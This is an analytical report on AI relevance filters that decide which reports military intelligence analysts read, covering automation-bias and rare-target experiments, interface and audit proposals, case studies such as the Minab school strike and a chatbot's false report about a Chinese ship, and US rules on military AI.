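Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft they saw belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, randomly right or wrong, and the person could switch to it. After AI advice, the estimated switching rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16% among those who knew most.

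A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more. But switching answers was often right, and most participants had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. An analyst who has read a whole report is in a much better position than they were to disagree with a filter.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public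 about 18%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the groups also differed in other ways and took the test three years apart, so the study can't prove it.

Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as too little trust. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

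These results are fairly encouraging about reports that the filter shows by mistake. Training may help with those too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training made 32 intelligence analysts better at telling AI-generated images from real ones. Wrongly shown reports mainly waste analysts' time. In *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), language models sorting articles about cyber threats often found more than 90% of the relevant ones, but typically fewer than 40% of the articles they accepted were relevant. At that precision, analysts would spend at least two hours rejecting irrelevant reports for every 100 they read.

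The study by Kahn and colleagues does not cover reports that the filter hides from analysts. They say their design could not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Overlooking rare reports

People are also more likely to miss visible things when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

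The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 test cases in one session and missed only 12% of the cancers. They knew that the session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But all six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during normal work.

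This effect is a point in favor of filtering. The best filter in the first example raises the share of relevant reports from 2% of everything received to 31% of the queue, so analysts should overlook fewer of them there. Relevant reports become harder to spot among the discarded ones, however, because they make up only ten of those 2,840, or 0.35%, which is about as rare as cancer in ordinary breast screening. The experiments used images, so the effect may be larger or smaller with text.

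People also miss more when they are looking for something vaguely defined. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and for anything in a broad category. When the particular objects were four times as common as the broad-category targets, people missed 5% of the particular objects and 37.5% of the broad-category targets. An analyst who has read dozens of reports about militia checkpoints may similarly overlook a report that fits only "anything else that threatens the port."

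Making people slow down doesn't seem to stop them from missing rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas a person hasn't yet looked at. Planted targets worked better. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the screens contained one. Adding 50 screens with a T, and telling the students after each whether they had found it, helped them find more of the rare Ts on the other 250. Later experiments showed that this mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones.

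Other evidence on planting is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

A unit could still mix some old relevant reports into its audit sample and tell the reader that a report is old as soon as they have judged it, so that no old warning ends up in a new assessment. Even if this doesn't make the reader more alert, the unit can measure how many relevant reports the reader overlooks. The planted reports should cover many kinds of event, since reports of buried bombs probably won't prepare anyone to notice a drone delivery.

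### The deepCOM experiment

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) describe a German experiment that tested whether AI tools help military analysts under time pressure. The tool was deepCOM, a prototype that uses a collection of texts to answer questions, with links to its sources. It also summarizes each text and highlights names, places and dates. The participants were 29 soldiers, most or all of them studying for a master's degree in intelligence. Fourteen used the AI functions, while the other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

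Both groups worked with the same 50 news articles, chosen around the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas," but only about a third were directly useful. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing a source for each answer, and five more to judge how likely various claims were. Seven experienced analysts set the standard by doing the same tasks without AI or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average.

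The AI group scored 18.2 points on average and the keyword group 11.5. The gain came from questions with factual answers. On questions that required an argument, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The AI group's probability judgments were also somewhat closer to the experts', and its members were no more confident in their judgments than the keyword group was, which is a good sign because the tool could easily have made people overconfident.

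The AI search failed on two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack. None had, but the tool gave a wrong answer because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. If an analyst asks such a tool who is planning to attack the port, it could give a name even when nobody is planning an attack.

The experiment was small and covered one scenario, and one of the researchers worked at the AI company Aleph Alpha. The results are good evidence for AI-assisted search and summaries used together, but they don't show what happens when software removes reports from view, because both groups could open all 50 articles.

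### Summaries and their sources

A summary can hide part of a report, just as a cut-off can hide a whole one. If software shortens the farmer's report to "Farmer found a package in a field," the analyst won't see the mention of a drone. Many incident reports are only a few sentences long, and it is better to show those in full.

For longer material, every sentence of a summary should link to its source, although analysts may stop following the links. For *SMARTBOOK*, Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten intelligence analysts and had them try a system that drafts situation reports from news stories. The analysts wanted sources they could trace and at first checked them closely, but they checked less as they came to trust the system. In an automatic test, the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of the system's sentences. Yet an expert who edited 94 of the summaries to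 professional standards removed less than 2.5% of the text. Either the test was too strict or the expert let unsupported sentences through.

Newer systems cite sources more accurately. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes one with 96% citation accuracy, but warns that drafting a report is far from producing verified intelligence. Verification is also an open problem for users. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks researchers how to confirm that a summary can be traced to its sources.

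Analysts probably check less carefully when their workload is heavy. In an essay in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2026), Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that busy analysts may accept AI-generated text uncritically, and recommends labeling which parts of a product came from AI. A label alone won't make anyone check, so the software could also show the source sentence beside each summary sentence to save the analyst a click. A supervisor could then compare a few random pairs each week.

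### What the screen should show

The experiments above give only indirect guidance on whether analysts should see a score for each report or just a ranked list. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, but in only 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. So trained users may make good use of honest information about how reliable a tool is.

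A score of 23% beside a report looks informative, but it may be badly calibrated, and it can influence the analyst's mark, which is later used to retrain the filter. The screen should therefore show the filter's latest tested recall and list the reports in order, but reveal each score only after the analyst has marked the report. But analysts then can't tell whether the 40th report is nearly as promising as the first. Dividing the list into two or three broad bands would help, though the bands would also influence the marks somewhat.

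The screen should also show what the filter set aside. An analyst who finishes a queue of 160 reports may feel the work is done, so the last line could read "2,840 reports unread, about ten of them probably relevant." The estimate of ten would come from the latest audit.

Explaining why the filter discarded each report is harder. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that designs work better when they prompt people to check the output themselves. Analysts also would not read 2,840 separate explanations. Grouping the discarded reports by source, place and unfamiliar word would be more useful. With a line such as "ten discarded reports contain 'drone,' a word not in the training data," the analyst would know which reports to open.

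Analysts should also be able to search the discarded reports, preferably from the same search box as everything else. This takes little work to provide, but it helps only an analyst who already suspects that something is missing. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study could search every document and still stopped after finding a fifth of the relevant ones. Searching by meaning may work better than searching by keyword, and deepCOM's search could match different spellings of an Arabic place name. But if the search uses the same model as the filter, it may rank the same reports last. The search should also return the reports themselves, not just an answer, because of the fault that the trick questions exposed.

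### Regular turns at unfiltered reading

A unit can also rotate analysts off the filtered queue and give them a random sample of all incoming reports. In the RAND report *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) recommend that the Air Force plan for the possible loss of analysts' skills as it adopts AI, and suggest datasets for practice. They offer this advice as a precaution, not as an experimental finding. Reading unfiltered reports would provide similar practice on current events.

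These turns can also serve as an audit. In eight hours, an analyst can read an unfiltered selection of 240 of the 3,000 reports in the first example. On average, about five will be relevant, including 0.8 that the filter hid. Reading 240 discarded reports instead would find only slightly more hidden ones, 0.85 on average. Relevant reports are also nearly six times as common in the unfiltered selection as among the discarded reports, which may help the analyst stay alert. But eight hours is longer than it takes to read the whole filtered queue, so a small unit might manage only half a day of unfiltered reading a week.

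### Comparison with an analyst who has no filter

An analyst without a filter also misses most reports, so a fair comparison gives analysts with and without a filter the same reports and the same time. Reading the best filter's queue takes five hours and 20 minutes. The table shows what an analyst could find in that time, assuming the analyst recognizes every relevant report.

| Method | Reports read | Relevant reports found, out of 60 |
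|---|---|---|
| No filter, reports chosen at random | 160 | 3 |
| No filter, choices five times better than chance | 160 | 16 |
| Poorer filter from the first example (50% recall) | 140 | 30 |
| Best filter from the first example (83% recall) | 160 | 50 |

Even the poorer filter does better than an analyst who is quite good at guessing from senders and subject lines. The table also overstates what the unaided analyst could do, because glancing at 3,000 subject lines at five seconds each would take more than four hours. The numbers are invented, but the deepCOM result suggests the same thing, since the keyword group had the same articles and the same 30 minutes. A unit with far more reports than it can read is probably better off with a reasonably good filter.

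Still, people and filters miss different things. In the earlier example of ten reports of drone deliveries a day, an analyst who reads a random 5% of all reports has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them in a day and a 92% chance over five days, while the filter shows none. Real analysts don't choose at random, and one who ignores farmers' tips could also miss all the drone reports, but a colleague may read those tips. When a whole unit shares a filter, everyone misses the same reports. An analyst without a filter also knows that thousands of reports are unread and can tell the commander.

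A unit can run this comparison on its own reports by giving two groups of analysts the same old, fully labeled reports and the same number of hours, turning the filter on for only one group, and counting the relevant reports each group finds. Some of the reports should describe a kind of event missing from the filter's training data, because the unaided group is most likely to do better on those.

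## Cases of intelligence missed, misplaced or wrongly believed

Armed forces publish so little about their filters that the comparison above uses invented numbers. Inquiries and leaks have documented some intelligence failures in much more detail. In three of the four cases below, somebody had the right information but it didn't change the decision. In the fourth, false information nearly started a military operation. No relevance filter is known to have hidden a report in any of them, so they can't be used to estimate how often filters fail. But a unit can check whether its own filter and feedback would have helped in each case or repeated the mistake.

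### Fort Hood, 2009

On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. Between December 2008 and June 2009 he had sent 18 messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher in Yemen. The FBI was investigating Awlaki and had obtained the messages. In 2012 the Webster Commission, led by a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, published its account of what went wrong.

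An agent and an analyst in San Diego reviewed dozens of Awlaki's messages on a typical working day, on top of other duties. They picked out Hasan's first message, which asked whether a Muslim soldier who killed American comrades would count as a martyr, and worked out that the sender might be an Army officer. They completed the first step of triage, finding a rare relevant item among many, without machine learning.

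The failures came after January 2009, when San Diego sent the first two messages to the FBI's task force in Washington, the city where Hasan worked. The Washington office took weeks to assign the job, and the investigator who got it didn't start until late May, when it was due. He spent about four hours on it, found favorable evaluations in Hasan's Army file and decided against an interview. He didn't search the database that held the rest of Awlaki's messages.

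Meanwhile, the San Diego pair read more of Hasan's messages without connecting them to the man they had already reported. The database did not link a new message to earlier ones from the same address, so a reviewer had to remember the name or think of searching for it. San Diego also held back a wider report because someone misread "comm. officer" in Hasan's personnel record as communications officer, instead of commissioned officer, and worried that Hasan might see the report.

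The Webster Commission criticized the follow-up, the workload and the search tools, but recommended no disciplinary action. The Senate's homeland security committee had been harsher in 2011, concluding that the FBI and the Defense Department had enough information to recognize the danger and failed to act on it. Some of Hasan's later messages looked harmless, including one about an essay prize, so reading all 18 together might not have made the danger clear.

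A filter that scores each report only by its own words could easily repeat San Diego's mistake, because it would give a low score to a message about an essay prize whoever sent it. It would help to add a simple rule that once an analyst marks a report "useful," the software shows everything else from or about the same person for the next six months. For Hasan, that would have meant 16 more messages, or about half an hour of reading at two minutes each. The rule needs a limit, since some people, such as a local police chief, appear in reports every day.

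### Israel before October 7, 2023

Hamas's attack on southern Israel on October 7, 2023 killed about 1,200 people. In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's roughly 40-page attack plan more than a year earlier. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border through cameras also said that their superiors had dismissed reports of unusual activity.

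The Israeli military published its own inquiries in February 2025, and the domestic security service, Shin Bet, published a summary of its findings a week later. Both reported that Israeli officials had believed Hamas was deterred and had not treated the plan as a real threat. On the night before the attack, officers also knew that people in Gaza had activated Israeli SIM cards, among other signs, but judged that no large attack was imminent.

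In a Washington Post report of December 2024, some former Israeli intelligence officers complained that Unit 8200's enthusiasm for AI and data engineering had weakened its warning work, which depended on people who knew Arabic and could take their concerns to senior commanders. According to an earlier New York Times report, the unit had also stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort.

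The known facts support only part of that complaint. The intelligence services obtained the plan, an analyst connected it to the exercise, and the warning reached a colonel. The official inquiries put more weight on beliefs about Hamas's intentions than on tools, and no public evidence shows that software kept the warning from anyone. The abandoned radio channel fits the complaint better. Dropping a source is like giving all its reports a score of zero, and the unit could not check what it had missed because it no longer collected the channel's traffic.

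The signs on the last night illustrate a different weakness, which is that a filter that scores every report separately does not combine their evidence. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a major attack on any given night, and each of four signs is five times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign alone raises the chance to about 0.5%, and an officer might reasonably attribute it to an exercise. If the signs are independent, all four together multiply the odds by 5⁴ = 625 and raise the chance to 38%. The true figure would be lower because real signs would not be fully independent, as an exercise could produce several at once. The filter leaves this calculation to the analyst, who can do it only after receiving all four reports.

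Feedback could have made things worse. If the colonel had marked the warning "not useful" because he disbelieved it, the filter would have learned to give lower scores to reports of Hamas training for an invasion. A trust score like the one in JP Morgan's test might also have discounted the analyst. Separate fields for relevance and belief would have kept later warnings in the queue, but would not have made the colonel believe them.

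A low cut-off would not have been enough either. Reading a report takes two minutes, so a 1% chance that it matters can justify showing it. Moving troops to the border is a much bigger commitment, and a commander will reasonably want stronger evidence first, so a warning can pass triage and still not be acted on.

### Minab, February 28, 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab during school hours. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. President Trump later said, "I don't think it was us."

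The number of dead is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation, gives several figures. Doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies on the first day and warned that this was probably too low. Iranian state media soon reported 168 dead. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total between 157 and 168. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave a higher figure, at least 175, reported in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

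The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported from satellite images that between 2013 and 2016, someone fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still labeled it a military target when it sent the data to U.S. Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

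An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times later, but nobody updated the database. A US official confirmed to the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the discovery did not spread far enough between agencies.

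The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the old one. When asked about these flaws, the DIA did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

For a unit that retrains a filter, the 2019 note is an example of feedback saved in the wrong place. The analyst gave the kind of correction a good feedback system needs, and may have assumed it would reach whoever needed it. A unit can test that assumption by picking 50 recent corrections at random and checking whether each one changed the record it was meant to change. If all 50 did, the unit can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of corrections fail to do so. If several did not, the unit should fix the way corrections get to the records before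 it asks analysts for more feedback.

#### The warnings that commanders bypassed

A later report suggested that the database was not the only cause. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026), Cohen recalled earlier CNN reporting that senior commanders had received database warnings that their intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, but approved strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

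Both accounts can be true, because the commanders could have known that much of their data was old without knowing about the note on what was wrong in Minab. General warnings are also easy to override when there are many of them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry a warning that the data is old, and a proper check takes half an hour, so that checking them all takes 200 hours. A note that one building has become a school requires only one such check. Linking the databases would therefore have helped even commanders in a hurry, but it could not have guaranteed that they would read the note.

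They also had another chance to catch the error through target vetting, an optional military process that checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

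#### Maven's part in the strike

The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan its strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and drew up options for the attack.

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign, said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have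 revealed the school. That may be true of a system set up to make those checks, but it doesn't establish what Maven checked.

Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says Claude had a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents, and that Maven itself suggested targets.

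In September, Bloomberg published the findings of officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan retelling, lists the findings as outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had shortened some of the preparation from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

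Erfan's headline is stronger than his text, which describes AI as one of several causes. The same is true of a French account of the Bloomberg investigation, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. Erfan treats this as a fix for the fault that investigators described. The new function is good evidence that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one in February.

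The label that wrongly identified the school as a base predated Maven, and in none of these accounts did the software make that mistake itself from new evidence. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven passed the label along with "a false aura of analytical confidence," which would be serious but is unproved. The more specific claim is that staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance. If so, they made an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not measure.

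A unit can prevent this kind of misunderstanding by testing the software with planted records. Engineers could give it 20 test sites whose data is ten years old or contradicts a recent report, then tell everyone how many it flagged. If it flagged none, they would know not to rely on it to catch such problems.

#### What happened to the lessons

Feedback after the strike was also poor. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages, and by Cohen's account it had completed the first two within a week. By early July, nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Central Command had also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviewing the service members involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it.

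A US official disputed the criticism, telling CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could have. An independent investigation may well be better at assigning blame, but a unit that has just found a serious error needs to know within days whether the same error affects its other targets. It can search for other buildings with old labels before anyone decides who was at fault.

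### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

Unlike the Minab case, in which a true correction had no effect, an incident a few months into 2026 involved a false report that US forces began to act on. During the Iran war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command circulated a report that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Armed personnel were preparing to board it, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. CNN described the incident in September, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) is the fullest retelling.

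The analyst had entered information from US Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official intelligence report, and sent it out.

The analyst's exact question is not public. Its wording matters because the answer to "Could this be used in a nuclear weapon?" is yes for many ordinary industrial goods, while "What is this material?" invites a different answer. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The use of classified databases suggests a government system, unless the analyst pasted the material in. It is also not known which officials caught the error or what made them look.

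The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false." The actual cargo is unknown, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also notes. Neither the Pentagon nor the commands reporters contacted had commented. The main events are plausible, but outsiders can't check how the chatbot went wrong.

Even a fairly accurate tool will produce false alarms about something this rare. Suppose ten cargoes in 100,000 contain nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot recognizes nine of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent cargoes along with those nine, so a flagged cargo would have only about an 8% chance of containing components. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise the figure. An 8% chance justifies looking up the item on the manifest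 but is a poor basis for boarding another country's vessel.

A triage filter would not have stopped this report, because it scores whether a report is relevant to a requirement, not whether it is true. Nuclear components on a Chinese ship in a war zone would rightly score near the top for almost any commander. The filter might even have spread the error by showing the report to more people faster. The official format probably made matters worse, since readers normally take it to mean that somebody has checked the contents.

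The format could also lead a second analyst's search tool to cite the finished report as confirmation of the original suspicion, although both come from the same chatbot answer. Each report should therefore record which statements came from a source and which from a model. The checker also needs the original manifest, because a polished summary of a wrong answer contains nothing to check the answer against.

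After withdrawing such a report, the unit should notify everyone who opened it and mark it as relevant but false, so that the filter doesn't learn to give lower scores to true reports about nuclear cargo. It is not publicly known whether Special Operations Command told all the recipients.

### Why a dropped report rarely becomes public

No public account appears to describe a machine-learning filter that hid a relevant military report from the analyst who needed it. The closest is the claim that Maven failed to flag bad data about Minab, which concerns a missing alert about a known target rather than a discarded report. The lack of accounts may mean that few units let software hide reports, or that their filters seldom drop anything important, but such failures would rarely be discovered even if they were common.

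Take the filter from the earlier example, which hides ten relevant reports in a normal week, or 520 a year. Suppose 1% of those concern an event serious enough for an inquiry. Investigators search the stored reports in half of these cases, the unit has kept the filter's score in half of those, and one finding in ten becomes public. The expected number of public cases is then

520 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.13 a year

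or about one every eight years. These shares are guesses, and a hundred units with such filters would produce about 13 cases a year between them. But if only a few units have used such filters for a few years, an empty public record is weak evidence that the filters are safe.

The four cases above became public largely because people remembered what had happened. The San Diego reviewers had read Hasan's messages, the Israeli analyst had argued with a colonel, and a sailor or pilot ready to board a ship knows that somebody canceled the order. When a filter hides a report, no analyst can remember seeing it. An inquiry may then record only that the report "was not acted on," which doesn't show whether a filter hid it or a tired person skipped the subject line.

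Secrecy makes discovery even less likely. The Minab strike has had more scrutiny than any discarded incident report is likely to get. Yet according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold its nearly finished findings on the strike until after the November 3 elections at the earliest.

The person most likely to notice a dropped report is the one who wrote it. A patrol leader who reported a drone delivery and then hears that headquarters knows nothing about drones has good reason to complain, but can't tell whether anybody read the report. Software could show writers whether an analyst has opened their reports and let them ask for a second look. Some would ask too often, and others might stop writing if they saw how few of their reports were read. Allowing each patrol one request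 a week would limit the extra reading, and each relevant report found this way would also give the unit a training example that the filter had hidden.

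## Who checks the filter, and what records they need

People seldom notice a filter's mistakes unless they look for them, and an inspector needs the authority to look and records to examine. In the United States, that authority comes from rules written mainly for other purposes. No public federal rule appears to deal specifically with software that selects which reports an analyst reads.

### Which US rules apply

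In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). "Traceable" matters most for a filter, because it calls for methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit. "Reliable" means the Department tests a tool for a defined use and keeps testing it in service. The principles cover all of the Department's AI, including filters, but they set no minimum recall and don't specify which records to keep.

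In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that prioritizes speed. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He counted some testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. If a unit replaced its filter's language model every month and checked each new version by reading 598 discarded reports, as in the earlier example, the checks would take 240 hours a year.

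Hegseth also told officials to judge AI tools by how much people use them and how they affect the mission. Usage is a poor measure of a filter's quality, since analysts may like using one that misses relevant reports. Recall could count as an effect on the mission, but only if the unit measures it.

In *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires analysts to draw on all the relevant information available, address critical gaps, and describe the data and methods behind their judgments. An analyst who worked from a filtered queue should arguably disclose it, with a line such as "based on 160 of 3,000 reports; about ten relevant ones probably went unread." However, the directive doesn't mention filters, and agencies enforce it by reviewing finished products, which don't show which reports a filter hid.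 A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, has the same limitation because it covers the sources of finished products.

Other rules protect US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, and some American companies and associations. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about them only under procedures the Attorney General has approved. The Defense Department's procedures generally give a unit five years to decide whether it may keep such information permanently. Most reports about militias near a port road won't name an American, but one about a kidnapped aid worker might. If the filter discards that report, nobody will read it to decide whether the unit may keep it, so the unit needs another way to find such reports within the five years.

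President Trump rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance included the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which required agencies to catalog and monitor high-impact uses of AI and barred them from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers.

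The new memorandum still requires testing, and it holds commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. A filter's outcomes include the reports it hides, so a filter would hardly meet this definition if the unit using it never sampled those reports.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center dismissed the memorandum's language on rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Two former officials were more positive in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the memorandum to mean that agencies must test a system before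 use, monitor it while it runs, and be able to cut it off. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust the White House to carry out the memorandum.

The memorandum ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems by early September and standard testing methods by early October. Much depends on these documents, but neither appears to be public, and parts of the testing methods may be classified.

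### Weapons, generated text and sorting

The strictest approval rules apply to weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon may need new approval if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. A filter that retrains every night can change just as much without anyone outside the unit knowing.

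NSPM-11 also orders an update of this directive. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research center CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would treat the software connecting the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. That definition might cover a tool that sorts reports to choose targets, but it would probably still exclude a filter for reports about the safety of a road.

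Rules on AI-generated text don't fit a filter either, because a filter doesn't write text. It affects a finished assessment by causing information to be left out, which a warning label on AI-written text would not reveal.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command" and "not within the software itself." This is sensible, but an analyst can't be responsible for a report that the filter hid. Whoever approved the filter's cut-off should be responsible for hidden reports, so the unit has to record that person's name.

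NATO's principles leave a similar gap. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Explainability is the main addition to the American list, and it would give an inspector better grounds to ask why a filter hid a report. But the principles are as general as the American ones, and members apply them mostly through national procedures.

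### What inspectors have found

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes AI policy, and the services and agencies carry it out. The Department's inspector general (2024) evaluated how the office governs AI and found that the policy was badly late. A directive setting out the office's powers, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the coordination required and a shortage of staff, and said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's role. The inspector general also noted that the Department's toolkit for applying its AI principles is voluntary.

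The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It supplied another overdue document, an implementation plan, and said it was issuing the missing policy, a directive that has since come out. The inspector general examined only strategy and policy, and left the CDAO's tools for a possible later evaluation.

In August 2025 the Department moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the office's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters said it would bring research and deployment closer together.

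The most recent outside review is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the review, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was responsible both for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring and for streamlining rules that slow its adoption. A small staff with both responsibilities may find it hard to tell a unit to delay adopting AI.

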